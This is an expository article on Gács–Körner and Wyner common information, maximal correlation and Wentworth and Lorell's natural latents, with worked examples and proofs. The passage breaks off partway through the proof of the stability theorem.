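# Gács–Körner common information and natural latents

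## Gács and Körner, 1973: what two observers can both compute with certainty

In information theory, Gács–Körner common information measures how much two correlated random variables have in common, counting only what an observer of each variable can work out alone, with no communication and no risk of different answers. Péter Gács and János Körner introduced it in 1973 and showed that it is usually far smaller than the statistical dependence between the variables. It is very often zero. In 1975, Aaron Wyner proposed a different measure, the least information that explains a correlation. In AI alignment research, John Wentworth and David Lorell have since developed natural latents, variables that come close to being both shared and explanatory, to find concepts that different minds can translate between.

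*Gács-Körner Common Information*, part of the manual for dit, a software package that computes information measures, explains the idea as a game. Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms. In each round, two symbols, x and y, are drawn at random from a joint distribution that both players know in advance. Alice sees only x and Bob sees only y. Each then writes down a symbol, and the two written symbols must match every time. Always writing 7 would satisfy this rule but reveal nothing about the draw, so the players look for the strategy whose matching symbol is hardest to predict.

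### Entropy, mutual information and latents

"Hard to predict" has a standard measure. The entropy of a random variable U, in bits, is

H(U) = −Σ p(u) log₂ p(u),

where the sum runs over the values u that U can take. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a constant has an entropy of 0. Roughly, entropy is the average number of yes-or-no answers it takes to pin down the value. The conditional entropy H(U|V) is the average uncertainty about U that remains once V is known, and it is zero exactly when U is a function of V.

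Alice's variable X and Bob's variable Y are the two *views*. Their mutual information,

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

is the average number of bits that one view tells about the other. It is the same in both directions, and it is zero exactly when the views are independent. Take two fair bits that differ with probability 0.1. Before looking at Y, Bob faces 1 bit of uncertainty about X. Afterwards he faces the uncertainty of a coin that lands "different" one time in ten, which is 0.469 bits. The mutual information is the remaining 0.531 bits. This pair of noisy bits will serve as the running example.

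A *latent* is an additional variable Λ, defined by its probability distribution given the views. It often stands for a hidden cause. The conditional mutual information I(X;Y|Λ) measures the dependence that remains between X and Y once Λ is known, and it is zero when X and Y are conditionally independent given Λ. A latent can account for all of the correlation between the views even if neither observer can compute it. Karakasis and Saad (2026) give an example in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*. Toss three fair coins A, B and C, each showing 0 or 1, and let X = A·B and Y = A·C. The views are correlated only because they share A. Once A is known, X depends only on B, and Y only on C. But if Alice sees X = 0, she cannot tell whether A was 0, and the same is true for the observer who sees Y = 0.

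Gács and Körner were after what is available to both. Their common information is

K(X;Y) = max H(W), over all W with W = f(X) = g(Y),

where f is Alice's rule, g is Bob's, and the two rules must agree with probability 1. The variable W that attains the maximum is the *common part* of X and Y. If X = (A, B) and Y = (A, C), with the same three coins, the common part is A and K is 1 bit. For the products A·B and A·C, K is 0.

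### The graph of possible pairs

We can find the common part by drawing a graph, without searching over functions. The graph has one dot for each value of X and another for each value of Y, and an edge joins x to y whenever the pair (x, y) has positive probability. If x and y are joined, then f(x) must equal g(y), since otherwise the players would sometimes write different symbols. If y is also joined to another value x′, then f(x) = g(y) = f(x′). The same reasoning applies along any path, so all dots connected by a path must get the same symbol.

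So W must take the same value throughout each connected component of the graph. It can take different values on different components, because each player knows which component the current draw belongs to. The common part is the label of the component, and K is the entropy of that label. Ahlswede and Körner (2006) prove this in a slightly more general setting in *On Common Information and Related Characteristics of Correlated Information Sources*, a manuscript from 1974.

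Here is a joint distribution, adapted from the one in the dit manual, in which the graph has three components:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 | Y = 2 | Y = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X = 0** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| **X = 1** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| **X = 2** | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| **X = 3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

When Alice sees a 2 or a 3, she knows that Bob sees the same number. When she sees a 0 or a 1, she knows only that Bob sees a 0 or a 1, so the best common answer gives both numbers the same label. The three labels have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so K = 1.5 bits.

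K can never exceed the mutual information, and the proof is short. Let W be any variable that Alice computes as f(X) and Bob as g(Y). Adding W to X changes nothing, because X already fixes W, so I(X;Y) = I(X,W;Y). The chain rule for mutual information splits that quantity into I(W;Y) + I(X;Y|W). And since Y fixes W as well, I(W;Y) is simply H(W). Hence

I(X;Y) = H(W) + I(X;Y|W).

The last term is never negative, so H(W) ≤ I(X;Y) for every W the players could use, and therefore K ≤ I. Equality holds exactly when the common part W satisfies I(X;Y|W) = 0, which means that X and Y are independent given W.

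The table meets that condition. Inside the block of 0s and 1s all four pairs are equally likely, so Alice's and Bob's symbols are independent once the block is known, and I is also 1.5 bits. Suppose the four probabilities change from 1/8 each to 0.2 for each matching pair and 0.05 for each mismatched one. Mutual information rises to about 1.64 bits, because Alice's symbol now helps predict Bob's within the block. K stays at 1.5 because all four pairs are still possible, so the players can't extract anything more from the block without sometimes disagreeing.

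A much smaller change in the table lowers K far more. Giving the pair (1, 2) a one-in-a-billion chance merges the block of 0s and 1s with the block of 2s, which reduces K to about 0.81 bits. A second such pair linking the 3s to the rest would reduce it to zero. K depends only on which pairs are impossible and on the total probability of each block. Ahlswede and Körner conceded that at first glance this "may seem unsatisfactory".

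In the running example, all four pairs of bits are possible, so the graph has one component. Therefore K = 0, even though I = 0.531 bits.

If Alice and Bob share a bit perfectly, so that Y = X, K and I are both 1 bit. If a fresh random bit then replaces Bob's in 1% of rounds, the two differ in only one round out of 200, because half of the fresh bits happen to match Alice's. Mutual information falls from 1 bit to 0.955, but K falls from 1 to 0, and it would do so even if the replacement happened in one round out of a trillion. K is therefore a discontinuous function of the distribution. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) contrasts it with Wyner's measure, which is continuous.

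### Long sequences and a small chance of error

Information theorists rarely require absolute certainty. In Shannon's theorem on data compression, an encoder that handles long sequences and accepts a tiny chance of failure needs only about H(U) bits per symbol. Accepting a similar chance of failure might also help Alice and Bob. Over a thousand rounds of the running example, their sequences share 531 bits of mutual information, from which they might be able to extract a few hundred matching bits with a negligible risk of mismatch.

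Gács and Körner proved the claim in the title of their 1973 paper, "Common information is far less than mutual information" (*Problems of Control and Information Theory*, volume 2, pages 149–162). Wyner restated their set-up on the first page of his 1975 paper, which Tan reproduces in *Common Information and Non-Interactive Correlation Distillation* (2021). Alice observes n independent draws Xⁿ = (X₁, …, Xₙ), and Bob observes the matching draws Yⁿ. Alice computes an answer fₙ(Xⁿ), and Bob computes an answer gₙ(Yⁿ). Their answers may differ for any particular n, but the probability that they differ must go to zero as n grows. The players' score is the entropy of the answer divided by n, which is the number of bits they agree on per symbol.

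The two observers can score K by applying the exact rules f and g to each draw separately. Gács and Körner proved in 1973 that no strategy does better in the limit. In the running example, the score tends to zero even though a thousand draws contain 531 bits of mutual information.

In *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem*, Csirmaz (2023) calls the original argument "quite involved" and says it relies on deep theorems about ergodic processes. Csirmaz's much shorter proof uses three quantities, defined for any variable Z: I(X;Z|Y), I(Y;Z|X) and I(X;Y|Z). The first two are small when X and Y each give nearly all the information about Z that the pair gives. The third is small when Z explains the dependence between X and Y.

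Suppose Alice and Bob can agree on R bits per symbol, and let Z be the value they agree on. Each sequence nearly determines Z, so I(Xⁿ;Z|Yⁿ) and I(Yⁿ;Z|Xⁿ) are both below nε, where ε can be made arbitrarily small. Because Z contains about nR bits of the information the sequences share, the remaining dependence between them, I(Xⁿ;Yⁿ|Z), is at most about n(I(X;Y) − R).

The proof relies on pooled draws having no advantage over a single draw. Csirmaz shows that for any variable defined on n draws, there is a variable on a single draw whose three numbers are each at most 1/n of the corresponding number for the original. Taking the limit as ε goes to zero then gives a variable Z* on one draw for which I(X;Z*|Y) and I(Y;Z*|X) are exactly zero and I(X;Y|Z*) is at most I(X;Y) − R.

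If I(X;Z*|Y) = 0, then for a given y, the distribution of Z* is the same for every x that can occur with it. If I(Y;Z*|X) = 0, the same holds with the views exchanged. The distribution of Z* is therefore constant along every path in the graph, so Z* can depend on the views only through the component label. When there is a single component, Z* is independent of both views, so I(X;Y|Z*) = I(X;Y) and R must be zero. When there are several components, Z* can explain at most as much of the dependence between the views as the label W does. So I(X;Y|Z*) is at least I(X;Y|W) = I(X;Y) − K, and R ≤ K.

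Ahlswede and Körner found that even a helper who sees both sequences cannot find more common information than Alice and Bob can each compute alone. In their scheme, one recipient wants to reconstruct Xⁿ and another wants Yⁿ. The helper broadcasts a message to both, and each recipient also gets a private message from someone who sees only the sequence that recipient wants. The broadcast and private messages together may use at most H(X) bits per symbol for the first recipient and H(Y) for the second, so no broadcast bit can be wasted on either. Under these limits, the highest possible broadcast rate is again K.

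### Witsenhausen and maximal correlation

The 1973 theorem is about rates. A rate of zero bits per symbol is compatible with two observers extracting a single reliable bit from a million draws, which would be enough for some purposes. In 1975 Hans Witsenhausen ruled out even that single bit too.

His tool was *maximal correlation*. The ordinary correlation coefficient detects only linear relationships. Maximal correlation, written ρ here, is the highest correlation attainable between any function of X and any function of Y:

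ρ = max E[f(X) g(Y)],

where E is the average and the maximum runs over functions with mean 0 and variance 1. It is 0 when the views are independent and can never exceed 1.

*On Maximal Correlation, Hypercontractivity, and the Data Processing Inequality* (Anantharam, Gohari and colleagues, 2013) reviews a direct way to compute ρ for variables with finitely many values. It uses the matrix Q whose entry for the pair (x, y) is p(x,y)/√(p(x)p(y)). The singular values of Q are the factors by which it stretches space along its principal directions. The largest is always 1, and the second largest is ρ. In the running example, each matching pair has probability 0.45 and each mismatched pair 0.05, so Q has 0.9 on the diagonal and 0.1 off it. Its singular values are 1 and 0.8, so ρ = 0.8.

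Witsenhausen proved that ρ does not grow when Alice and Bob pool independent copies of their data. The matrix for two independent draws is the Kronecker product of the matrices for each draw, and its singular values are all the products of one singular value from each factor. For two draws of the noisy bits, they are 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.64. For n draws, they are powers of 0.8, from 1 downwards, so the second largest, which is ρ, is always 0.8.

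From there it takes one line to bound the disagreement. Let Alice compute an answer F from Xⁿ, and Bob an answer G from Yⁿ. Each answer is +1 or −1, and each value has probability one half. Both answers have mean 0 and variance 1, so their correlation cannot exceed ρ. That correlation is the probability that they agree minus the probability that they differ, which gives

1 − 2 Pr(F ≠ G) ≤ ρ, and therefore Pr(F ≠ G) ≥ (1 − ρ)/2.

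In the running example, the floor is 0.1. Alice and Bob reach it by each reporting their first bit and ignoring the rest. They could not do better even with a million more draws and unlimited computing power.

Repeating the draws does not help the players agree, even though repetition usually overcomes noise. If each player takes a majority vote over three draws, they disagree 13.6% of the time, which is more often than if they each used a single draw. Repetition works over a noisy telephone line because the speaker chooses to say the same thing three times. Alice can't choose to repeat a bit, because each draw is a new random one. Her three bits often split two to one, and then a single flip can change Bob's majority.

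Players can disagree less often by making their answers more predictable. If both answers take the value +1 with the same probability a, the same calculation shows that the chance of disagreement is at least 2a(1 − a)(1 − ρ). For the noisy bits with a = 0.1, this bound is 3.6%. When ρ < 1, the bound reaches zero only if a is 0 or 1, which means both players always write the same fixed symbol. In their account of Witsenhausen's result, Anantharam and colleagues state that the probability of agreement can approach 1 with answers of non-negligible entropy if and only if ρ = 1. For finite variables, ρ = 1 exactly when the graph of possible pairs has more than one component.

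When a fresh random bit replaces the shared bit 1% of the time, K collapses to 0, but the maximal correlation ρ falls only from 1 to 0.99, and the lower bound on the disagreement rate rises from 0 to 0.5%. For many practical purposes, a bit that matches 199 times out of 200 is as good as a shared one. But over a thousand draws, the chance that Alice's and Bob's raw sequences match throughout is below 1%, and by the 1973 theorem, no processing can turn those sequences into long strings that almost surely agree.

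Witsenhausen's approach extends to continuous variables, where the original definition runs into difficulties because a continuous W has infinite entropy. Karakasis and Saad explain that, under mild conditions, a non-constant common variable exists exactly when the maximal correlation ρ is 1. For two jointly Gaussian variables, ρ is the absolute value of the ordinary correlation coefficient, so K = 0 for every Gaussian pair whose correlation lies strictly between −1 and 1. At a correlation of 0.999, the mutual information is about 4.5 bits, but if Alice and Bob try to agree only on whether each number is above or below its mean, they still differ about 1.4% of the time.

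## Wyner, 1975: the least information that explains a correlation

Wyner considered K before proposing his own measure, but dismissed it as an approach "which, it turns out, does not work" (Tan reproduces the page). According to Ahlswede and Körner, he objected that K depends only on which pairs of values are impossible.

Wyner started from a case that leaves little room for dispute. If X = (X′, V) and Y = (Y′, V), where X′, Y′ and V are independent, then the views share V, and a sensible measure should give H(V). He asked how far any pair of variables could be split in this way, into one common segment and two private ones. In his answer, nobody has to be able to compute the common segment. It only has to account for the correlation:

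C(X;Y) = min I(X,Y;Λ), over all latents Λ with I(X;Y|Λ) = 0.

The condition means that X and Y are independent given Λ, and I(X,Y;Λ) is the number of bits of information Λ contains about the pair. Λ = X always satisfies the condition, because X is fixed once we know it and so can't be correlated with Y. I(X,Y;Λ) is then H(X). Λ = Y also satisfies the condition and gives H(Y), so C is at most the smaller of H(X) and H(Y).

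The information a latent shares with the variables it explains can be less than the latent's entropy. The coin A in the products A·B and A·C has an entropy of 1 bit, but it shares only 0.549 bits with the pair of products, because A remains uncertain when both are 0.

### The hidden bit behind two noisy bits

For the running example, two fair bits that differ with probability 0.1, the cheapest latent is a third fair bit. Toss Λ, then let each view copy it, with an independent chance a of a flip. The views differ when exactly one copy flips, so we need 2a(1 − a) = 0.1, which gives a = (1 − √0.8)/2, or about 0.053. The pair has an entropy of 1.469 bits. Given Λ, each view has only the uncertainty of a 5.3% flip, which is 0.298 bits, so

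I(X,Y;Λ) = 1.469 − 2 × 0.298 = 0.873 bits.

Wyner proved that no latent does better, so C = 0.873, against I = 0.531 and K = 0.

A short argument shows why. If the two values of each bit are written as +1 and −1, the product XY averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Suppose a latent Λ makes the views independent, and s and t are the means of X and Y given Λ. Then XY has mean st given Λ, so st must average 0.8. Since st is at most (s² + t²)/2, the average of (s² + t²)/2 must be at least 0.8, which means the latent has to predict the views well. The entropy left in a bit with mean s is a decreasing, concave function of s², so the total left in both views is largest when s² and t² always equal 0.8. A 5.3% flip produces a mean of ±√0.8.

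### Two machines that imitate the pair

Wyner gave C two practical meanings. In the first, two machines must imitate n independent draws of the pair, with one printing a sequence Xⁿ and the other printing Yⁿ. Each machine can toss its own coins, but the two can't communicate, so any correlation must come from a random number M that both receive. If M is equally likely to take any of 2ⁿᴿ values, the machines share R random bits per draw. Wyner proved that C is the smallest R that suffices.

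The obvious scheme for the noisy bits is to share n coin tosses. The first machine prints them unchanged, and the second flips each one with probability 0.1. This uses 1 shared bit per draw.

In Wyner's scheme, both machines hold the same list of sequences of the hidden bit Λ, drawn in advance from its distribution. Each machine looks up sequence number M and prints a copy, flipping each bit with probability 0.053 independently of the other machine. A list of all 2ⁿ sequences would give exactly the right distribution, again for 1 bit per draw, but a much shorter list gives nearly the right distribution. The random flips spread each listed sequence over about 2^(0.596n) likely pairs of outputs, and there are about 2^(1.469n) likely pairs to cover, so a little over 2^(0.873n) sequences are enough. A thousand draws therefore take about 873 shared bits.

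*Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (Yu and Tan, 2022) gives the general result, the soft-covering lemma, which shows that every rate above I(X,Y;Λ) works for any latent Λ that makes the views independent. No rate below C works, because the machines act independently given M, so M is itself a latent and must carry at least about C bits per draw.

Wyner measured the imitation's error by relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and required the error per draw to vanish as n grows. Yu and Tan report that the minimum rate stays the same if the total error must vanish. Perfect imitation, however, can require more shared randomness, even if the machines may use messages of varying length. For the noisy bits, it requires strictly more.

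### The Gray–Wyner network

The second meaning comes from a compression problem that Robert Gray and Wyner studied in 1974. An encoder sees both Xⁿ and Yⁿ and sends three messages to two receivers. The first message goes to both receivers over a shared link, at R₀ bits per draw. The other two go over private links, one to each receiver, at R₁ and R₂ bits per draw. The first receiver must recover Xⁿ from the shared message and its private one, and the second must recover Yⁿ in the same way.

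The three rates can never add up to less than H(X,Y), the cost of compressing both sequences together. Gray and Wyner showed that the encoder can build a code around any latent Λ, with R₀ = I(X,Y;Λ), R₁ = H(X|Λ) and R₂ = H(Y|Λ). Adding these gives

R₀ + R₁ + R₂ = H(X,Y) + I(X;Y|Λ).

The network's wasted rate is therefore exactly the correlation that Λ fails to explain. It is zero only when the views are independent given Λ, and C is the smallest shared rate at which this is possible.

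For the noisy bits, the encoder can send 0.873 bits per draw on the shared link and 0.298 on each private link, for a total of 1.469. If it leaves the shared link idle, it must send 1 bit to each receiver, for a total of 2, which is 0.531 more than necessary. However, each receiver then gets only 1 bit per draw, the minimum needed to describe its sequence, instead of 1.171. As in Ahlswede and Körner's broadcast scheme, K is the most that the shared link can carry when each receiver gets only this minimum.

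When K and C differ, an engineer has to choose between sending less and receiving less. *Lossy Common Information in a Learnable Gray-Wyner Network* (de Andrade, Harell and Bajić, 2026) describes a neural network that compresses images for two computer-vision tasks. The network has one shared channel and two private ones, and it can be trained to prioritise reducing either the total sent or the total received. Across six vision benchmarks, it consistently outperformed compressing the image separately for each task.

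### Why mutual information lies between K and C

A latent that explains a correlation must carry at least as many bits as the correlation contains. Suppose that I(X;Y|Λ) = 0. Learning Λ in addition to Y can't reduce what we know about X, so I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Y,Λ). By the chain rule, the right-hand side is I(X;Λ) + I(X;Y|Λ), which is just I(X;Λ). And Λ tells at least as much about the pair as about X alone. Hence I(X;Y) ≤ I(X,Y;Λ) for every latent that qualifies. Combined with the earlier proof that K ≤ I, this gives

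K(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Y) ≤ C(X;Y).

The chain rule also shows where the extra bits go. For any latent that makes the views independent,

I(X,Y;Λ) − I(X;Y) = I(X;Λ|Y) + I(Y;Λ|X).

The terms on the right measure the information Λ gives about each view beyond what the other view gives. For the noisy bits and their hidden bit, each term is 0.171 bits. These two terms also measure how far a latent is from being shared, so a gap between C and I means that natural latents must have some error.

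Ahlswede and Körner used this identity to prove that C = I exactly when K = I, a fact they called "somewhat surprising". If C = I, both terms on the right are zero for the best latent. By the path argument in Csirmaz's proof, that latent can then depend on the views only through the component label, so it carries at most K bits about them. Hence C ≤ K, and all three quantities are equal. Conversely, if K = I, the views are independent given the common part, which carries K bits, so C can't be larger than I.

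Karakasis and Saad cite an equivalent condition that Wyner credited to M. Kaplan. The three quantities coincide exactly when X = (X′, V) and Y = (Y′, V), with X′ and Y′ independent given V. This is the case Wyner started from, except that X′ and Y′ may now depend on V.

### Extraction and explanation

K is a maximum over variables that Alice and Bob can each extract, and C is a minimum over variables that explain their correlation. Adding a third view can lower K and raise C. Suppose three fair coins are tossed and each of three observers sees a different pair. Any two observers have one coin in common, so K and C are both 1 bit for every pair of views. For all three views together, K is 0 because no coin is visible to everyone, and C is 3 bits because a latent that makes all three views independent must specify every coin. *Wyner's Common Information* (Xu, Liu and Chen, 2013) proves that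 C never falls when another view is added, and remarks that this is the opposite of what the name "common information" suggests.

Either view alone determines the common part, but even both views together don't determine the hidden bit behind the noisy bits. If both noisy bits are 0, the hidden bit is still 1 about 0.3% of the time, and if they differ, it is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

K and C also respond very differently to noise, as two fair bits show:

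| Chance that the bits differ | K | I | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 0 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.714 | 0.942 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.189 | 0.610 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A little noise reduces K to zero but hardly changes C. At first, C falls more slowly than the mutual information, because explaining a weaker correlation can still require a detailed latent. Erasures are a more extreme case. Let Y be a copy of the fair bit X that goes blank with probability p. The mutual information is 1 − p bits, but Yu and Tan report a result by Paul Cuff that C stays at one bit until p exceeds one half. At p = 0.5, C is twice the mutual information.

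Ahlswede and Körner thought "common information" was a misleading name for such a quantity, since what two variables have in common should not exceed their mutual information. They preferred "indecomposable entropy", the part of H(X,Y) that separate encoders can't handle without raising the total rate. They also argued that it is meaningless to ask which notion is right, because each depends on the network connecting encoders and decoders. Their complaint about the name seems fair, but it doesn't weaken Wyner's theorems, which are about how much information an explanation needs.

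### Gaussian views

C is hard to compute in general, but Gaussian pairs have a simple formula. Let X and Y have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation ρ between 0 and 1. Take three independent standard Gaussian variables Λ, N₁ and N₂, and set

X = √ρ Λ + √(1−ρ) N₁ and Y = √ρ Λ + √(1−ρ) N₂.

These views have the required variances and correlation, and they are independent given Λ. The determinant of their covariance matrix is 1 − ρ², and it shrinks to (1 − ρ)² once we know Λ. For Gaussian variables, the information gained is half the logarithm of the ratio:

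I(X,Y;Λ) = ½ log₂((1 − ρ²)/(1 − ρ)²) = ½ log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)).

Xu and colleagues proved that no latent that makes X and Y independent can carry less information about them. Let D₁ and D₂ be the mean squared errors of the best guesses of X and Y from such a latent. The squared difference between X and Y averages 2(1 − ρ). Given the latent, X and Y vary independently, so their errors cannot cancel, and this average must be at least D₁ + D₂. Therefore D₁D₂ is at most (1 − ρ)². The latent must carry at least ½ log₂(1/D₁) bits about X and ½ log₂(1/D₂) bits about Y. Because X and Y are independent given the latent, its information about the pair is I(X;Λ) + I(Y;Λ) − I(X;Y). This is at least ½ log₂((1 − ρ²)/(D₁D₂)), which is no lower than the value above.

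So C = ½ log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)). Subtracting the mutual information, −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), leaves

C − I = log₂(1 + ρ).

At ρ = 0.9, I is 1.198 bits and C is 2.124 bits. As ρ approaches 1, I and C grow without limit, but their difference approaches one bit.

No finite message can specify an arbitrary real number exactly, so the Gray–Wyner network needs an error tolerance. Xu and colleagues let each receiver reconstruct its sequence to within a set mean squared error. They found that the smallest shared rate that keeps the total rate at its minimum is exactly C for every tolerance up to 1 − ρ. The shared link carries a description of Λ, which gives each receiver a rough version of its own sequence, and the private links supply the finer detail.

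### A common part that explains only some of the correlation

K is zero for both the noisy bits and the Gaussians, but other pairs have a common part W alongside other correlation. Any latent Λ that makes such a pair independent must determine W. Alice computes W from X and Bob computes it from Y, so their answers are independent given Λ. Their answers are also always equal, which is possible only if Λ fixes them. The latent therefore needs K bits to determine W, plus enough information to account for the correlation that remains within each block. So C is K plus the average of Wyner's measure over the blocks.

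Suppose Alice sees a fair coin A and a bit U, and Bob sees the same coin and a bit V. U and V are the noisy bits from the running example, generated independently of A. The common part is A, so K = 1. The noisy bits add 0.531 bits to the mutual information and 0.873 bits to the least information needed to explain the correlation, so I = 1.531 and C = 1.873. Alice and Bob both know A with certainty, but A leaves 0.531 bits of their mutual information unexplained.

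## Natural latents, 2021 to 2025: one variable that is both shared and explanatory

A natural latent must, at least approximately, satisfy two conditions: it explains all of the correlation between two observers' data, and each observer can work it out alone. The coin that Alice and Bob both see fails the first condition because it leaves part of their correlation unexplained. The hidden bit behind two noisy bits explains all of the correlation, but neither observer can work it out.

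Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, arrive at this demand from a problem about translation. Two agents, such as a human and an AI, have learned to predict the same views, X and Y. Unlike the players in the guessing game, each agent models both views, and the two give every pair (x, y) the same probability. But each explains the correlation with its own latent, Λ′ for the human and Λ for the AI. Models that make identical predictions can have completely different internal structures, as the philosopher W. V. O. Quine stressed in 1975. So the human's concept of a tree might correspond to nothing in the AI, even if their predictions always agree. Wentworth and Lorell ask when the human can be sure that Λ′ is a function of Λ, whatever latent the AI uses.

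### From distant information to natural latents

The idea goes back to Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Each whisper can lose information about the original message but can't add any. The amount left can't fall below zero, so it approaches a limit, and near the limit each step loses almost nothing. The information that survives a long line is therefore passed on almost perfectly by the later steps. If every player flips a bit with probability 0.1, only 0.008 bits of information about the original remain after ten steps, whereas the length of a message survives if every player gets it right.

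Wentworth proved that perfect transmission requires some function of one message to equal some function of the next with probability 1. This is Gács and Körner's condition f(X) = g(Y), where X and Y are neighbouring messages.

The constraint may hold only in the limit. Suppose someone cuts two strings to match the length of a first one, then two more to match each of those, and so on, with a small independent error in every cut. No string exactly matches its parent, but the average length in one generation gets closer and closer to the average in the next, because each generation has more errors to average out. The averages preserve the original length to within about the error of a single cut.

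In a 2022 episode of the AXRP podcast, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he explained why this might matter for AI. His "natural abstraction hypothesis" is that many kinds of mind converge on roughly the same concepts, that people mostly use these concepts too, and that the concepts summarise information relevant at a distance. He argued that babies must already have a short list of candidate concepts, because they learn the word "apple" from one or two examples, far too few to pick out one rule from all the possible ways of sorting images. If an AI's list resembles ours, researchers have some hope of finding human concepts inside the AI.

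At the end of 2023, Wentworth and Lorell introduced natural latents, which require two or more views and a pair of conditions, but no long chain. In July 2024, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* gave shorter proofs for latents that each view nearly determines. The version of their paper dated March 2025 still used the looser, stochastic conditions, and the September 2025 version adopted the deterministic ones.

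### Mediation and redundancy

A latent Λ satisfies *mediation* if X and Y are independent given Λ. Its mediation error is I(X;Y|Λ), the correlation it leaves unexplained.

Λ satisfies *redundancy* if either view alone gives all the information about Λ that the pair gives. The redundancy errors are I(Λ;Y|X), the information Y adds about Λ once X is known, and I(Λ;X|Y), the information X adds about Λ once Y is known. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that satisfies redundancy a *redund*, whether or not it satisfies mediation.

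A *stochastic natural latent* satisfies both conditions, exactly or within stated errors. The three errors are the three quantities Csirmaz used to prove the Gács–Körner theorem.

A *deterministic natural latent* must satisfy a stricter redundancy condition in which each view nearly determines its value, so H(Λ|X) and H(Λ|Y) are both small. Since I(Λ;Y|X) can't exceed H(Λ|X), every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one. The converse fails because attaching an independent fair coin toss to a natural latent leaves the three stochastic errors unchanged but raises H(Λ|X) and H(Λ|Y) by 1 bit each.

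Wentworth and Lorell's usual example is a die of unknown bias. The two views are a run of 1,000 rolls and a second run of 1,000 rolls of the same die. If we record only whether each roll is a six, the bias reduces to one number, the die's long-run frequency of sixes, which we call Λ. The runs are independent given Λ, so mediation is exact. Each run also gives a good estimate of Λ, typically within about 1.2 percentage points for a nearly fair die, so redundancy looks plausible too.

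But a good estimate isn't quite enough, because however long the first run is, a second run of the same length halves the variance of the estimate. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) calculates that this leaves a redundancy error of about half a bit for each run. The deterministic test is harder still to pass, because an exact real number has infinite entropy given either run. We can round the bias, and the 2024 post therefore refers to the bias "to reasonable precision". Coarser rounding lets us determine the rounded value more reliably from one run, but the runs then share more information once we know that value.

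We also can't substitute the frequency of sixes in the two runs combined, although it is almost the same number as the bias, because subtracting the number of sixes in the first run from the combined total gives the number in the second. For a nearly fair die, the mediation error is about 5 bits.

The example works far better if the bias has only a few possible values. Suppose a factory makes equal numbers of fair and loaded dice, and the loaded ones show a six half the time. Let Λ be the type of die. Mediation is still exact, and after 1,000 rolls H(Λ|X) is below 10⁻²⁹ bits, so the type is, for practical purposes, a deterministic natural latent.

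### When an exact natural latent exists

Wyner's definition requires exact mediation, so C is the least information about the views that an exact mediator can carry. Gács and Körner's definition requires exact deterministic redundancy, meaning that Λ = f(X) = g(Y), so K is the highest entropy that such a redund can have, and the common part W attains it.

Stochastic redundancy looks more permissive, because Λ can remain random even when both views are known. In the exact case, though, it gains nothing over K. When both redundancy errors are zero, P(Λ|x,y) equals both P(Λ|x) and P(Λ|y), so

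P(Λ|x) = P(Λ|y) for every pair (x, y) with positive probability.

By Csirmaz's path argument, Λ can then depend on the views only through the component label W. It therefore carries at most K bits about them, and anything else in Λ is noise.

An exact natural latent exists if and only if K = I = C. A latent that satisfies both conditions exactly must carry at least C bits about the views and at most K, which is possible only if all three are equal. Conversely, if they are equal, the common part W explains all the correlation between the views, so W is a natural latent.

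The joint distributions that qualify have a block structure. The values of X and Y fall into matching groups, and an X value from one group never occurs with a Y value from another. Within each block, X and Y are independent. The natural latent is the block's label, possibly with noise attached. The first table in the section on Gács and Körner has this structure. If X and Y are independent overall, there is only one block and the natural latent is a constant.

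We can also check the condition using the singular values of Q, the matrix used to compute maximal correlation. Each block contributes one singular value of 1, and independence within the block makes its other singular values 0. So an exact natural latent exists if and only if every singular value of Q is 0 or 1. The noisy bits have no exact natural latent because their singular values are 1 and 0.8.

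### Relaxations of K outside alignment

Information theorists and machine-learning researchers have also tried to make K less brittle. Salamatian and colleagues let one observer compute f(X) and limit H(f(X)|Y), the other observer's remaining uncertainty about f(X). This is deterministic redundancy with one error at zero and the other within that limit. For the noisy bits, a limit of 0.469 bits allows f(X) to be X itself, so the observers go from sharing nothing to nearly sharing a 1-bit variable.

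*Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2023) instead allows Z to be random, and maximises I(X;Z) subject to P(Z|x) = P(Z|y) for every possible pair (x, y). That constraint is exactly the stochastic redund condition, so by the argument above the maximum is still K. This approach is much easier than searching for two functions that always agree, because a neural network can compute a distribution for Z from each view and training can penalise any difference between the two.

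They tested the method on pairs of computer-generated scenes that matched in the object's shape, size and viewing angle but had different colours. The network's common variables captured 2.73 of the 3 bits needed to specify the size, 1.98 of the 2 bits for the shape and 3.83 of the 3.91 bits for the angle, but essentially nothing about the colours. These scenes have a common part by construction. If noise made every pair of images possible, K would be zero, and the network could find something only because of the softer training penalty.

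In both relaxations, the variable only has to be shared. It can leave any amount of the correlation unexplained, so it corresponds to a redund.

### The stability theorem

The translation problem needs a guarantee that still works when the conditions hold only approximately. Let Λ be a latent with a small mediation error, and let Λ′ be a variable that each view nearly determines. Then

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X;Y|Λ) + H(Λ′|X) + H(Λ′|Y).

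In words, a mediator nearly determines every redund. Wentworth and Lorell prove a version of this with diagrams of how probability distributions factor, but a few lines of entropy algebra are enough. First split the uncertainty about Λ′ into a part that X removes and a part that it doesn't:

H(Λ′|Λ) = I(X;Λ′|Λ) + H(Λ′|X,Λ).

The last term is at most H(Λ′|X). For the other term, adding Y can only increase the information about X, so the chain rule gives

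I(X;Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X;Y,Λ′|Λ) = I(X;Y|Λ) + I(X;Λ′|Y,Λ).

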